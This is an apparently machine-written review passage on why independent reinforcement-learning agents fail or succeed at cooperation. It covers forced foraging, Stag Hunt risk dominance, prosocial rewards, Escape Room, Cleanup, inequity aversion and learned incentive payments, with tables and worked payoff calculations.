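However, "forced" does not always mean that the task needs every agent. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which each food item's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels. With two or three agents, collecting an item requires all of them. With six agents of levels 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, every item has level 4, so a pair with levels 1 and 3 can collect one while the other four do something else.

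### Strict requirements with individual rewards

Christianos and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they combine a strict requirement with individual rewards. On an 8 × 8 grid with two agents, two items and 25 steps per episode, independent learners collected an average of 37% of the food, so they had learned something, but far less than the incentives seem to allow.

Their second test was a hunt in which at least two of three predators had to be next to the prey at the same time. A catch brought a reward of 1 each, leaving the map brought a penalty, and all other rewards were zero. Independent learners ended with an average return of −0.04, so they had not learned to catch the prey. Free-riding can't explain why none of them caught anything, although the task leaves some room for it because only two of the three predators are needed.

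Some agents in the same experiments shared their experience. Each agent kept its own policy but learned from the other agents' steps as well as its own, as if it had taken their actions and received their rewards. The algorithm gave more weight to actions that the learning agent was itself likely to choose. Sharing experience raised the score from 0.37 to 0.64 in forced foraging and from −0.04 to 1.93 in the hunt.

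This comparison separates the effect of incentives from the effect of learning. The agents with shared experience cooperated much more than the independent learners, although the tasks and rewards were the same and nobody added a contract or a punishment. The original incentives could therefore support more cooperation than the independent learners achieved. But shared experience is missing from the simple argument, and separate self-interested agents may have no access to one another's experience.

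Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing works because it makes agents improve at similar rates. In the hunt, a predator that has learned to approach the prey gets no reward if its partners haven't, so it can unlearn the right behaviour before they catch up. Mutual need makes this problem worse, because the fastest learner's reward depends on the slowest.

### Recent scores in forced foraging

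Newer experiments show that independent learners can do very well when a task needs two agents. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, used the same grid size and numbers of agents and items as Christianos and colleagues, but allowed 50 steps per episode. They also gave the agents a team reward equal to the sum of their individual rewards.

They compared independent methods with centralised training, in which the algorithm uses information about the whole group during training but each agent later acts on its own observations. IPPO and MAPPO both limit each policy update to a small change, but MAPPO evaluates the agents' actions using information about the whole group. QMIX gives each agent its own value estimates and trains a network to combine them into one estimate for the team.

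| Method | Training | Score, full view of the grid | Score, limited view | Failed loads, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | independent | 0.994 | 0.990 | 19% |
| IPPO | independent | 0.908 | 0.981 | 62% |
| MAPPO | centralised | 0.984 | 0.981 | 53% |
| QMIX | centralised | 0.442 | 0.593 | 39% |

A score of 1 means that the agents collected everything. Independent Q-learning did best, so agents can learn a task that strictly requires two of them without centralised training. Independent learning can score higher than the 0.37 reported in 2020, but the longer episodes and different algorithms make it hard to say what caused the improvement.

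At most about 5% of loading attempts failed because only one agent loaded when both were beside the food. Nearly all the other failures came from an agent loading while its partner was elsewhere. A failed load carries no penalty, so an agent may have kept trying until its partner arrived.

Results vary much more when a task needs three agents. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven centralised methods on forced foraging with a team reward. Each method trained for 10 million steps, and the scores are averages of the best policies from five runs. The table shows the scores of four methods on the tasks that need every agent. MAA2C, like MAPPO, evaluates actions using information about the whole group, while QPLEX is similar to QMIX but more flexible.

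| Agents, all needed | Grid | MAA2C | MAPPO | QPLEX | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 × 12 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 11 × 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Two agents on a 12 × 12 grid usually learned to collect most of the food. Three agents on a slightly smaller grid learned almost nothing, even though they could see further, and the seven methods not shown all scored zero there. Chance meetings become much rarer with each extra agent needed, and rarer still on a larger grid. If each agent happens to load beside a given item one step in twenty, a joint load happens one step in 400 with two agents and one in 8,000 with three.

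Larger groups sometimes did better. MAA2C scored 0.78 with five agents on a 20 × 20 grid and 0.71 with seven on a 30 × 30 grid. If these tasks set food levels by the three-lowest rule, they did not need every agent, which may partly explain the better scores. But the agents could also see further than in the three-agent tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how many agents were needed.

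### Good incentives that agents fail to discover

Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) show how much the difficulty of discovery matters in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents with a team reward on an 8 × 8 grid, and counted an episode as a success if the agents collected at least one item by a valid joint load. After 100,000 episodes of training, QMIX succeeded in 0.1% of episodes. VDN, a simpler method that adds the agents' separate value estimates, succeeded in about 50%, with large differences between runs.

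They then added small guiding rewards for progress, such as getting closer to food and being ready to load it together. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ was γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is a score for how promising state s is. If Φ stays fixed, the added rewards cancel out over an episode except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change. QMIX with guiding rewards succeeded in about 95% of episodes.

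A language model set the weights in Φ and sometimes changed them during training, so the guarantee did not hold exactly. But a version that kept the weights fixed within each phase of training also succeeded in more than 94% of episodes. The guiding rewards were only about a twentieth the size of the ordinary ones. They therefore probably helped the agents find the joint action and did little to change whether it was worthwhile.

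One shouldn't conclude too much from QMIX's failure, however. It scored 0.94 when Papadopoulos and colleagues trained it for longer on a forced task with the same grid size and the same numbers of agents and items. Small differences in training can affect whether agents find the joint action often enough to learn from it.

Agents that know they need each other may also have to agree on where to meet. In the forced foraging task in *NestRL* (2026), two agents share the reward for collecting three different items, and each can infer the other's choice only from its movements. If each picks an item at random, they pick the same one a third of the time. Their interests are identical, but each still has to learn to predict or follow the other.

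Some tasks avoid these difficulties by rewarding agents for part of the work. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses a task in which all three agents must load the only food item together. The team gets 0.33 the first time each agent reaches the food and 1 when the load succeeds, so it can earn almost half the total reward without loading anything. In PressurePlate, a game described in *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, agents stand on plates to hold doors open for one another. Each agent is rewarded individually, based on how close it is to its own plate. An agent that learns to stay there is being rewarded directly for its part of the job, so its success would be weak evidence that needing one another is enough.

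The forced versions of these games also remove an option that agents often have, which is to work alone. In ordinary Level-Based Foraging, Christianos and colleagues found that an agent that learned faster than the others increasingly collected the food it could lift alone, because its potential partners were still wandering about. The more time it spent on this food, the fewer chances the others had to learn to work with it.

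## The view that agents settle for the safe option

An agent that tries a joint task forgoes the reward it could get alone, and it may also be penalised if no partner joins it. On this view, these losses determine what agents learn. Early in training no agent is a reliable partner, so most attempts fail, and the agents abandon the joint task before they learn how large its reward is. They settle for a safe solitary option, even though they would all get more reward by cooperating and, once they were cooperating, none would gain by stopping.

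The usual model is the Stag Hunt, which has two stable outcomes. Hunting stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives both hunters the highest reward. If the reward for hunting stag alone is low enough, hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is safer for an agent unsure what the other will do. On this view, learners will usually end up hunting hare, even though neither hunter could gain by free-riding.

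### How a pair gives up on the stag

Suppose two agents get 4 each for hunting a stag together (R) and 1 each when both hunt hare (P). If only one hunts stag, the stag gores it and it gets −5 (S), while the agent hunting hare gets 3 (T). Both begin by choosing at random. An agent that hunts stag has no partner half the time, so hunting stag brings −0.5 on average, while hunting hare brings 2. Both agents therefore learn to hunt stag less often, which makes it even less likely that an agent hunting stag will have a partner.

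| How often each agent hunts stag | Average from stag | Average from hare | Rounds in which both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 20% | −3.2 | 1.4 | 4% |
| 5% | −4.55 | 1.1 | 0.25% |

The average reward from hunting hare also falls, because a hare hunter more often has a competitor, but the average from hunting stag falls faster. The agents hunt stag together less and less often, so they have little chance to learn that it yields 4. Eventually both hunt hare for 1 each, and an agent that has stopped trying stag cannot correct its low estimate of what stag is worth.

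Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above

p* = (P − S) ÷ [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With these payoffs, p* is 6/7, or about 0.86, and is the two-player counterpart of the orchard's tipping point. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, analyse agents that choose the best reply to what they expect of their partner and adjust that expectation after each round. The pair ends up hunting stag if both expectations start above p*, and hare if both start below it. If they start on opposite sides, the result depends on the learning rule.

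Their experiments used policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it brings more reward than the alternatives. In the matrix game, hunting together brought 2 and foraging always brought 1, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. Pairs of self-interested learners did poorly, and worse as the loss from hunting alone grew. In a second game, on a 5 × 5 grid, plants were worth 1 and a joint catch was worth 5 to each agent, but an agent that met the stag alone lost points. Higher risk reduced coordination there too.

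Agents can settle for the safe option even without such a loss. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) used a grid in which agents were not penalized for meeting the stag alone, so an agent that tried to hunt gave up only the plants it could have gathered. Independent learners did not learn to hunt together in any of the training runs.

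When the loss is large, hunting hare can be the right choice even with a partner that has learned to hunt stag. Suppose S is −20, and the partner still hunts hare one time in twenty because it keeps exploring. Hunting stag then brings 2.8 on average, compared with 2.9 for hunting hare.

### The chance of finding the stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, put a limit on the chance that policy gradient finds the better outcome. Their theorem covers Stag Hunts in which

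R − T = ε(P − S), with 0 < ε < 1.

So ε compares what an agent gains by joining a stag hunter with what it loses by hunting stag alone. Each agent's initial probability of hunting stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the pair ends up hunting stag is then at most

(2ε + ε²) ÷ (1 + 2ε + ε²).

In terms of ε, p* is 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below p*, both move towards hare. The chance of such a start is 1/(1 + ε)², so the limit is 1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

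This limit is generous because it counts every pair that starts on opposite sides of p* as a success. If both agents follow the exact gradient at the same speed, they learn to hunt the stag only when the average of their starting probabilities is above p*. The table applies both calculations to the payoffs that Tang and colleagues tested, R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1 (a, b and d in their notation), with four values of S (their c).

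| S | p* | Theorem's upper limit | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 26.5% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues ran PPO, the policy-gradient method behind IPPO and MAPPO, ten times for each value of S. PPO rarely reached the stag outcome, and its chance of success fell as S became more negative. Restarting from new random policies is a slow remedy because the number of restarts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is 101 when S is −100.

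Whether agents settle for the safe option depends as much on their assumed starting points as on the payoffs. Drawing those starting points uniformly gives some pairs a high initial probability of hunting stag, which untrained agents on a grid are unlikely to have.

### Giving one agent a stake in the other's reward

The remedy that Peysakhovich and Lerer propose is to make an agent prosocial, which means that it maximises

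(1 − α) × its own reward + α × its partner's reward.

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight. They prove that p* falls as α rises:

p* = [(P − S) − α(T − S)] ÷ [(P − S) + (R − T)].

When α is above a threshold, which is at most 1, the agent hunts stag whatever it expects its partner to do. In the milder Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, the threshold is 1/3. If its partner hunts hare, switching from hare to stag lowers the agent's own payoff from 1 to 0 but raises its partner's from 1 to 3, and at that weight the two effects balance.

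With S = −5, giving equal weight to both agents' rewards lowers p* from 6/7 to 2/7. Equal weights bring p* below one half in every Stag Hunt. When one agent hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the sum of their rewards is the same whichever agent hunts stag, so an agent with equal weights is indifferent between those two outcomes. If its partner hunts stag half the time, its choice depends only on how hunting stag together compares with hunting hare together, and hunting stag together always gives a higher total reward.

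A prosocial agent can help even if its partner remains selfish. As the prosocial agent hunts stag more reliably, its partner earns more by joining it. Both then get the highest payoff in the game, so even a designer who cares only about one agent's own reward may benefit from making that agent prosocial. In the exact-gradient calculation with S = −5, making one agent weight both agents' rewards equally raises the chance of reaching the stag outcome from 4% to 37%, and making both do so raises it to 84%. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix experiments, which used other payoffs and a different update rule, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

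In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner has no reason to cooperate with a prosocial agent. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent that weighs both rewards equally always cooperates. A selfish partner gets 3 by cooperating with it and 4 by defecting, so it learns to defect. The prosocial agent then gets 0, less than the 1 it would have got by defecting too. Making both agents prosocial would solve the problem, but a designer who controls only one would leave it open to exploitation by making it prosocial. Even in a Stag Hunt, a prosocial agent may keep getting the low payoff for hunting alone if its partner is too slow or too inflexible to learn to hunt.

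### Where one prosocial agent is not enough

The remedy worked less well in the grid Stag Hunt, where making one agent prosocial brought little improvement. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to the way the stag moves. It chases the nearest agent, so during random exploration the chased agent usually meets it alone and is injured. Even a prosocial agent then learns to keep away. If both agents are prosocial, the one not being chased also has a reason to approach the stag, because joining its partner produces a joint catch instead of an injury.

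A single prosocial agent helped more in their Harvest game, which differs from the apple-picking game of the same name. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking a young plant. If either agent picks a mature plant, both get 2. Agents that move at random often come across mature plants, so they soon experience the benefit of waiting. Once one of them waits, the other can easily learn to do so.

In another version of the grid Stag Hunt, the stag ran away from the agents. They never learned to hunt it, even when the penalty for meeting it alone was moderate, because they rarely reached it together.

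In larger groups, the effect of making one agent prosocial can depend on how the agents are connected. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five agents play the matrix Stag Hunt with their neighbours in a network, each using the same action against all of them. When four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When all five were connected to one another, any one agent had little influence.

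Another test used a weak-link game, in which each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort. The group coordinated poorly even when the multiple was high and all five agents were prosocial. If two agents share the lowest effort, neither can improve the result by working harder alone. Caring about the others doesn't help either agent find an improvement that requires both to change at once.

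### Training in altered games

Tang and colleagues propose reward randomisation, which changes the game's payoffs during training. A designer draws several random sets of payoffs, trains a pair of agents on each, and tests every pair in the original game. The best pair is kept and, if necessary, trained further with the original payoffs. Hunting stag may be hard to learn in the original game but easy in one where, for example, hunting alone carries no penalty. Once both agents hunt stag, neither gains by stopping, so restoring the original payoffs need not undo what they have learned.

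For the matrix Stag Hunt, Tang and colleagues prove that N random games produce at least one stag-hunting pair with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. The proof assumes that payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and that starting policies are random. Ten games therefore give a probability above 99%, however large the penalty in the original game.

They also tried the method in Monster-Hunt, where two agents on a 5 × 5 grid get 2 for each apple, 5 each for catching a monster together, and −2 for meeting it alone. Reward randomisation consistently found a better strategy than ordinary policy gradient, several methods designed to encourage exploration, and policy gradient with a shared reward. In that strategy, the agents first met and then moved towards the monster together. When apples were worth nothing, the agents learned a weaker strategy of standing together in one square and waiting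 for the monster.

Sharing the reward makes both agents fully prosocial, so the poor result for shared reward limits the case for prosocial agents. The agents still have to learn to hunt together while apples offer an easy reward. Changing the value of the apples or the penalty for a failed hunt makes this easier to learn.

Lerer and Peysakhovich did not change the rewards but gave the learners examples of successful hunting. In observationally augmented self-play, agents learn from their own rewards and from a small set of recorded situations, each paired with the action an experienced agent took. Training makes the agents more likely to take those actions. In the 8 × 8 grid game where independent learners had failed, a moderate number of examples often led agents to hunt together. Imitation without reward learning did not produce good hunters.

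The researchers first had to create the experienced hunters by changing the payoffs so that plants were worth nothing and hunting alone brought a small reward of 0.1. Standard learners could therefore master the hunt when they had no safe alternative. Both remedies show that the learners were capable of hunting together, but both depend on a designer who knows which outcome to look for or has examples of it. Self-interested agents left to themselves would not have this help.

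### Iron and gold

Coop Mining, a game from the collection *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), gives a larger group a choice between a safe task and a joint one. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold needs several miners and gives each of them a larger reward, so iron corresponds to the hare and gold to the stag. In the *SocialJax* version (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), six agents share the map, and two to four of them must mine the same gold ore within three steps to get 8 each. If nobody joins the first miner, or too many do, the ore returns to its original state and nobody gets a reward.

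Finding a partner may take longer than mining. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a two-agent version in which the partner is usually out of view, so the agents have to meet before they can mine gold. But they lose only time if an attempt fails. If trying for gold takes as long as mining one piece of iron, it gives a higher average reward than mining iron whenever a partner joins more than one time in eight. In the harsher Stag Hunts, a partner has to join much more often.

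Guo and colleagues found that agents with individual rewards did mine gold, though less than they could have. Their return averaged 446, compared with 727 when agents shared enough of their rewards that each valued another's reward a quarter as much as its own. Sharing more than this made little difference.

The individual learners recorded about 298 units of gold, compared with 522 for agents that fully shared their reward. These numbers fit the returns if each return is an average per agent and each ore is counted once for every agent that mined it. On that reading, gold supplied almost nine tenths of the individual learners' reward, so they had not simply settled for iron. However, agents with the best-performing degree of partial sharing recorded only 204 units, which does not fit their high return, so the gold counts deserve less weight than the returns.

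In the main experiments all six agents used one neural network, but agents with separate networks learned in much the same way.

Fear doesn't fully explain the shortfall either. Guo and colleagues compared the payoffs of cooperative and selfish policies in mixed groups and found that the incentive to defect was mainly greed. When enough agents mine gold, they neglect the iron, and an agent that collects it can earn more than the gold miners. Coop Mining resembles a Stag Hunt when gold miners are scarce, but with six agents and a limited supply of iron, some agents also have an incentive to leave a successful group.

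### Reaching the stag and keeping a partner

Several training methods reach the payoff-dominant outcome without changing the rewards. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) adapted Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid game and tested methods that build a population of policies, each trained to do well against a mixture of the earlier ones. Four versions, which differed in how they chose the mixture, all learned to hunt stag. So did self-play, which trained each new policy against the latest one.

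A fifth version also penalised variation in reward, and it learned to gather plants:

| Method | Stags caught | Times gored | Plants gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 28.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Population, mixture in Nash equilibrium | 28.1 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Population, penalty for variation | 0.5 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

This is strong evidence that learning agents do not always choose the safe option. Even self-play succeeded, although the game was derived from one in which selfish learners had done poorly. Plant gatherers were not especially safe when paired with each other, since the stag gored them more often than it gored the hunters in the other two rows.

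The plant gatherers had the advantage when Slumbers and colleagues paired them with stag hunters for 1,000 test episodes. The hunters, whose policies were fixed, kept pursuing the stag and were gored many times, while the gatherers avoided harm. Agents that have learned to rely on a partner can therefore do badly when paired with one that has learned the safe option.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) tests the same trade-off in a dynamic Stag Hunt. Two agents move around a 9 × 9 grid for 75 steps, pick up a stag or hare token, and then interact. Each gets 4 if both hold stag, but an agent that holds stag alone gets 0. An agent that holds hare gets 2 whatever its partner holds. On these payoffs alone, stag is better if the partner brings stag more than half the time. But stag also takes longer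 to collect, because the stag tokens are in the corners and the hare tokens are close to the agents' starting points.

Their algorithm estimates both agents' payoffs and computes the two policies together, with an adjustable aversion to risk. The less risk-averse pairs learned to bring stag and reached team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with returns near 20. Two methods without risk aversion also converged on stag, with returns between those two levels. Since a joint stag gives only twice the reward of a joint hare, the threefold difference means the hare pairs also interacted less often or mismatched their tokens more.

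Gonzales and colleagues tested how well these pairs cope with errors by replacing some of one partner's actions with a fixed action, such as a move in one set direction. As they replaced more actions, the stag pairs lost a much larger share of their return than the hare pairs. An agent that brings hare gets 2 from an interaction whatever its partner brings, whereas an agent that brings stag needs its partner to cross the grid and bring stag too.

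The test measured each pair's return relative to its own return without errors, which favors the hare pairs. A stag pair whose return without errors is near 60 can lose half of it and still earn more than a hare pair that loses nothing. The study also trained each method with only one random seed, so it provides little evidence of how often a given level of risk aversion leads to stag or hare.

Risk-averse agents can still work together. Gonzales and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game where two agents prepare soup and receive the same reward for each delivery. When 30% of the partner's actions were replaced, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. The risk-averse agents had also done about as well as the risk-neutral ones with their usual partner. Unlike a hare hunter, an agent in Overcooked can't protect its own reward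 by leaving its partner to fail.

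## The view that some agents will leave the work to others

On this view, cooperation breaks down when a task needs some of the agents but not all of them, or when those that do the work get less of the benefit than those that don't. An agent that cares only about its own reward does best if others do the work. As all the agents learn this, too few of them work, and often none do. More reliable partners make it more tempting to leave the work to them, unlike in the Stag Hunt.

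The orchard that needs three guards is a mild case, since selfish agents can settle there with three guards and two free-riders. Workers fare worse in two other games. They get none of the benefit in Escape Room, and in Cleanup they can share in it only by stopping work and walking to the apples.

### Escape Room

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Escape Room, written ER(N, M), which has N agents and a door that opens only while at least M of them pull a lever. At each step an agent chooses to stay put, go to the lever or go to the door. In the version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), an agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever, and every agent at the door when it opens gets 10. An episode lasts at most five steps. The original rules are slightly harsher, because an agent loses 1 point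 for any move, including a move to the door, if fewer than M agents are at the lever.

Suppose k agents pull and all the others wait at the door. If k is less than M, the door stays shut and the group's total is −k. If k is at least M, the total is

10(N − k) − k = 10N − 11k.

Each puller beyond the M needed lowers the total by 11, because it pays 1 and misses the 10 it would have got at the door. The best total therefore comes from exactly M pullers:

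10(N − M) − M.

With N = 5 and M = 3, if three agents pull, they lose 1 each and the other two get 10 each, for a total of 17. With four pullers the total would be 6, and with two it would be −2.

No selfish agent has a reason to be one of the three pullers. A puller gets −1 whatever the others do, while an agent that stays put gets 0. Even a pivotal agent loses by pulling, because the door it opens lets only others out, whereas a pivotal guard in the orchard gained 9. Escape Room therefore has no tipping point at which an agent trusts the others enough to make pulling worthwhile.

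Learning leads to the same result. If five agents begin by choosing among the three actions at random, at least three of an agent's four companions pull in one step out of nine. Waiting at the door earns an average reward of 1.1, staying put earns 0 and pulling earns −1, so the agents learn to wait at the door. Once each agent pulls only one time in ten, the door opens for a waiting agent in about 0.4% of steps. Yang and colleagues found that independent learners either stayed at the start or went straight to the door, and their total reward was negative. In Mohamed and colleagues' runs, five independent learners averaged a total reward of −0.3.

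### Schelling diagrams

Hughes and colleagues define a social dilemma with many players using two curves, which form a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The curves plot the payoffs for cooperating and defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. For any such number, a selfish player does better by choosing the action whose curve is higher.

These are the values for the orchard and Escape Room, with five agents and three needed:

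| Number of others who take part | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard: guard | −1 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Orchard: stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Escape Room: pull | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Escape Room: wait at the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The orchard and Escape Room have identical defection curves. The cooperation curve never rises above the defection curve in Escape Room, but in the orchard it does when two others guard, so each agent in a trio of guards does better by guarding than by defecting.

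In Escape Room, as in the orchard where only the non-guards eat, everyone does worse if all five agents pull the lever than if nobody does. The game is therefore a social dilemma only if cooperating means something other than always pulling the lever, such as taking turns. If each agent pulled the lever in three episodes out of five and left by the door in the other two, each would earn an average reward of 3.4 per episode.

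### Cleanup and its selfish learners

In Cleanup, an agent that cleans the river gives up time it could use to collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, and cleaning earns nothing directly. In Hughes and colleagues' version, new waste appears with probability one half at each step. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts with the river at that limit, so no apples grow until an agent has cleaned some of the waste.

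The river and the orchard are in different places, so an agent cannot clean and eat at the same time. A cleaner can walk over to the apples afterwards, but agents that stayed in the orchard will already have been picking them. The Schelling diagram therefore shows that an agent earns more by staying in the orchard if enough others clean, but earns nothing there if nobody does. Apple growth rises gradually as the river gets cleaner, so there is no fixed number of cleaners at which the task succeeds.

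Cleaning is also hard to learn, even for an agent that would benefit from it, because the apples appear many steps later and somewhere else. The agent has to connect them with the cleaning it did. Poor results in Cleanup can therefore come from free-riding, failure to learn, or both.

Hughes and colleagues' independent learners failed to find an outcome that was good for the group. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that most multi-agent learning algorithms do not cooperate in Cleanup at all. In Mohamed and colleagues' study, five independent learners collected 248 apples per 1,000-step episode, while the best groups collected more than 1,500. The results differed greatly between runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 198.

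The prediction that nobody will act is right for Escape Room but too strong for Cleanup, where selfish agents sometimes clean. On a small map with two agents, Yang and colleagues' selfish learners learned to clean, but then both rushed to the apples. With only one rival, a cleaner can expect to eat a larger share of the apples it helped to grow.

### Guilt about being ahead

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents wanted. They used a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain human behaviour in experiments. An agent i with reward rᵢ acts as if its reward were

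rᵢ − [α ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for being behind, which one can think of as envy. The β term is a penalty for being ahead, or guilt.

The formula assumes that all players receive their rewards at the same time, but agents in Cleanup eat at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals of reward. At each step, an agent's total becomes its new reward plus γλ times its previous total, where λ, like γ, controls how quickly older rewards lose weight. Their best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

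The guilt penalty applies at every step for as long as the gap lasts, so even a small coefficient adds up. If an agent has a running total of 20 and the other four have none, it loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 per step, which is the value of an apple. It can shrink the gap by helping the others eat, most quickly by cleaning the river.

In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned a large total reward. Selfish agents with the same learning algorithm did not achieve this. Envy did not help in the same way in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine an agent that has more apples, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

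Guilt seems to work partly by speeding up feedback. A guilty agent receives a penalty soon after it eats while others go without, long before the river fills up and the apples stop growing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. This fits their explanation, although any delayed penalty would be harder to learn from.

The main weakness is that selfish agents can exploit guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues needed a whole group of guilty agents to get cooperation, since a selfish agent among them could eat while the others cleaned. Guilt also has little effect when cooperation is only starting. An eater's penalty grows with the number of agents earning less than it does, so a single cleaner adds little to the others' penalties.

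Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) address exploitation in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action and judges the result from both positions. It learns two policies, one that weights the partner's estimated outcome positively and one that weights it negatively, and switches between them depending on how the partner behaves. One such agent could get an ordinary selfish learner to cooperate. The method covers only two players, where it is always clear who defected. It is much harder to tell which of five agents around a dirty river should have cleaned it.

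### Paying others to do the work

Yang and colleagues left the agents selfish but let them give one another rewards. In Escape Room, the two agents that leave by the door get 20 between them. If they give 2 to each of the three pullers, they give away 6 in total, and each puller gains 1 after subtracting the 1 it loses by pulling. No puller would then do better by leaving for the door, because all three must pull to open it. A puller that left would find the door shut and lose its reward as well.

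Giving agents an action that rewards another agent isn't enough for them to learn to influence others' behaviour with it. An ordinary learner credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. The recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the reward it was given, which usually takes many episodes. Within the episode, giving therefore appears only to reduce the giver's own reward.

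Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others, gives each agent a separate incentive function, a neural network that sets payments according to what the agent observes and what the others do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the environment and from one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using both kinds of reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
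4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environmental reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The last step requires an agent to calculate how its payments changed the others' policies. In the main version, it can read their parameters and see how they learn. In a decentralised version, it estimates their policies from their behaviour. Learning was slower in this version but still succeeded.

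Groups using this method came close to the best possible totals of 9 in ER(2, 1) and 8 in ER(3, 2), and reached the optimum in ER(5, 3). Agents with an ordinary payment action sometimes solved the two smaller games, but their results varied widely between runs.

In Cleanup with two agents, one became a full-time cleaner, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a centrally trained pair with a joint reward, and was well above that of two agents with a guilt term in their reward. To see which actions the harvester rewarded, Yang and colleagues paired it with scripted partners. For much of training, it gave far more reward for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. Late in training it began to reward misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and it had no recent examples to learn from.

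In Cleanup, the penalty for rewarding other agents had a weight of only 0.0001 when agents adjusted their incentive functions. With so small a penalty, the result shows that selfish agents can learn whom to reward, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so if the penalty had its full weight.

Payments do not always leave the worker better off, either. In a two-agent version of Escape Room where only one agent could use the door, the other learned to pull the lever even though its average reward, including payments, stayed below zero. Early payments had trained it to pull the lever. As it explored less, it was less likely to discover that it could do better by staying put, even when the payments no longer made up for the reward it lost by pulling.

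A central authority can also provide the incentives. In *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023), a separate program uses records of play to estimate which action is best for each agent and which is best for the group. Where the two differ, it changes the incentives until the agent's own best action is also the group's. The program does not need information about how the agents learn. With it, groups reached the optimum of 28 in ER(5, 2) and 45 in ER(10, 5), while selfish learners without incentives did poorly. But the incentives come from outside the group, so the method suits a designer who can add them, and the results do not show that agents would provide them themselves.

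### Judging others by one's own rewards

Inequity-averse agents need to know how much reward the others get. A simulation can supply this, but outside one an agent usually sees only what others do and what happens to them. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could use that information instead. During training, each agent saw the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then used the same method to estimate the others' rewards. For example, an agent that has left by the open door has learned that doing so gives a reward of 10, so when it sees another agent there, it estimates that agent's reward as 10.

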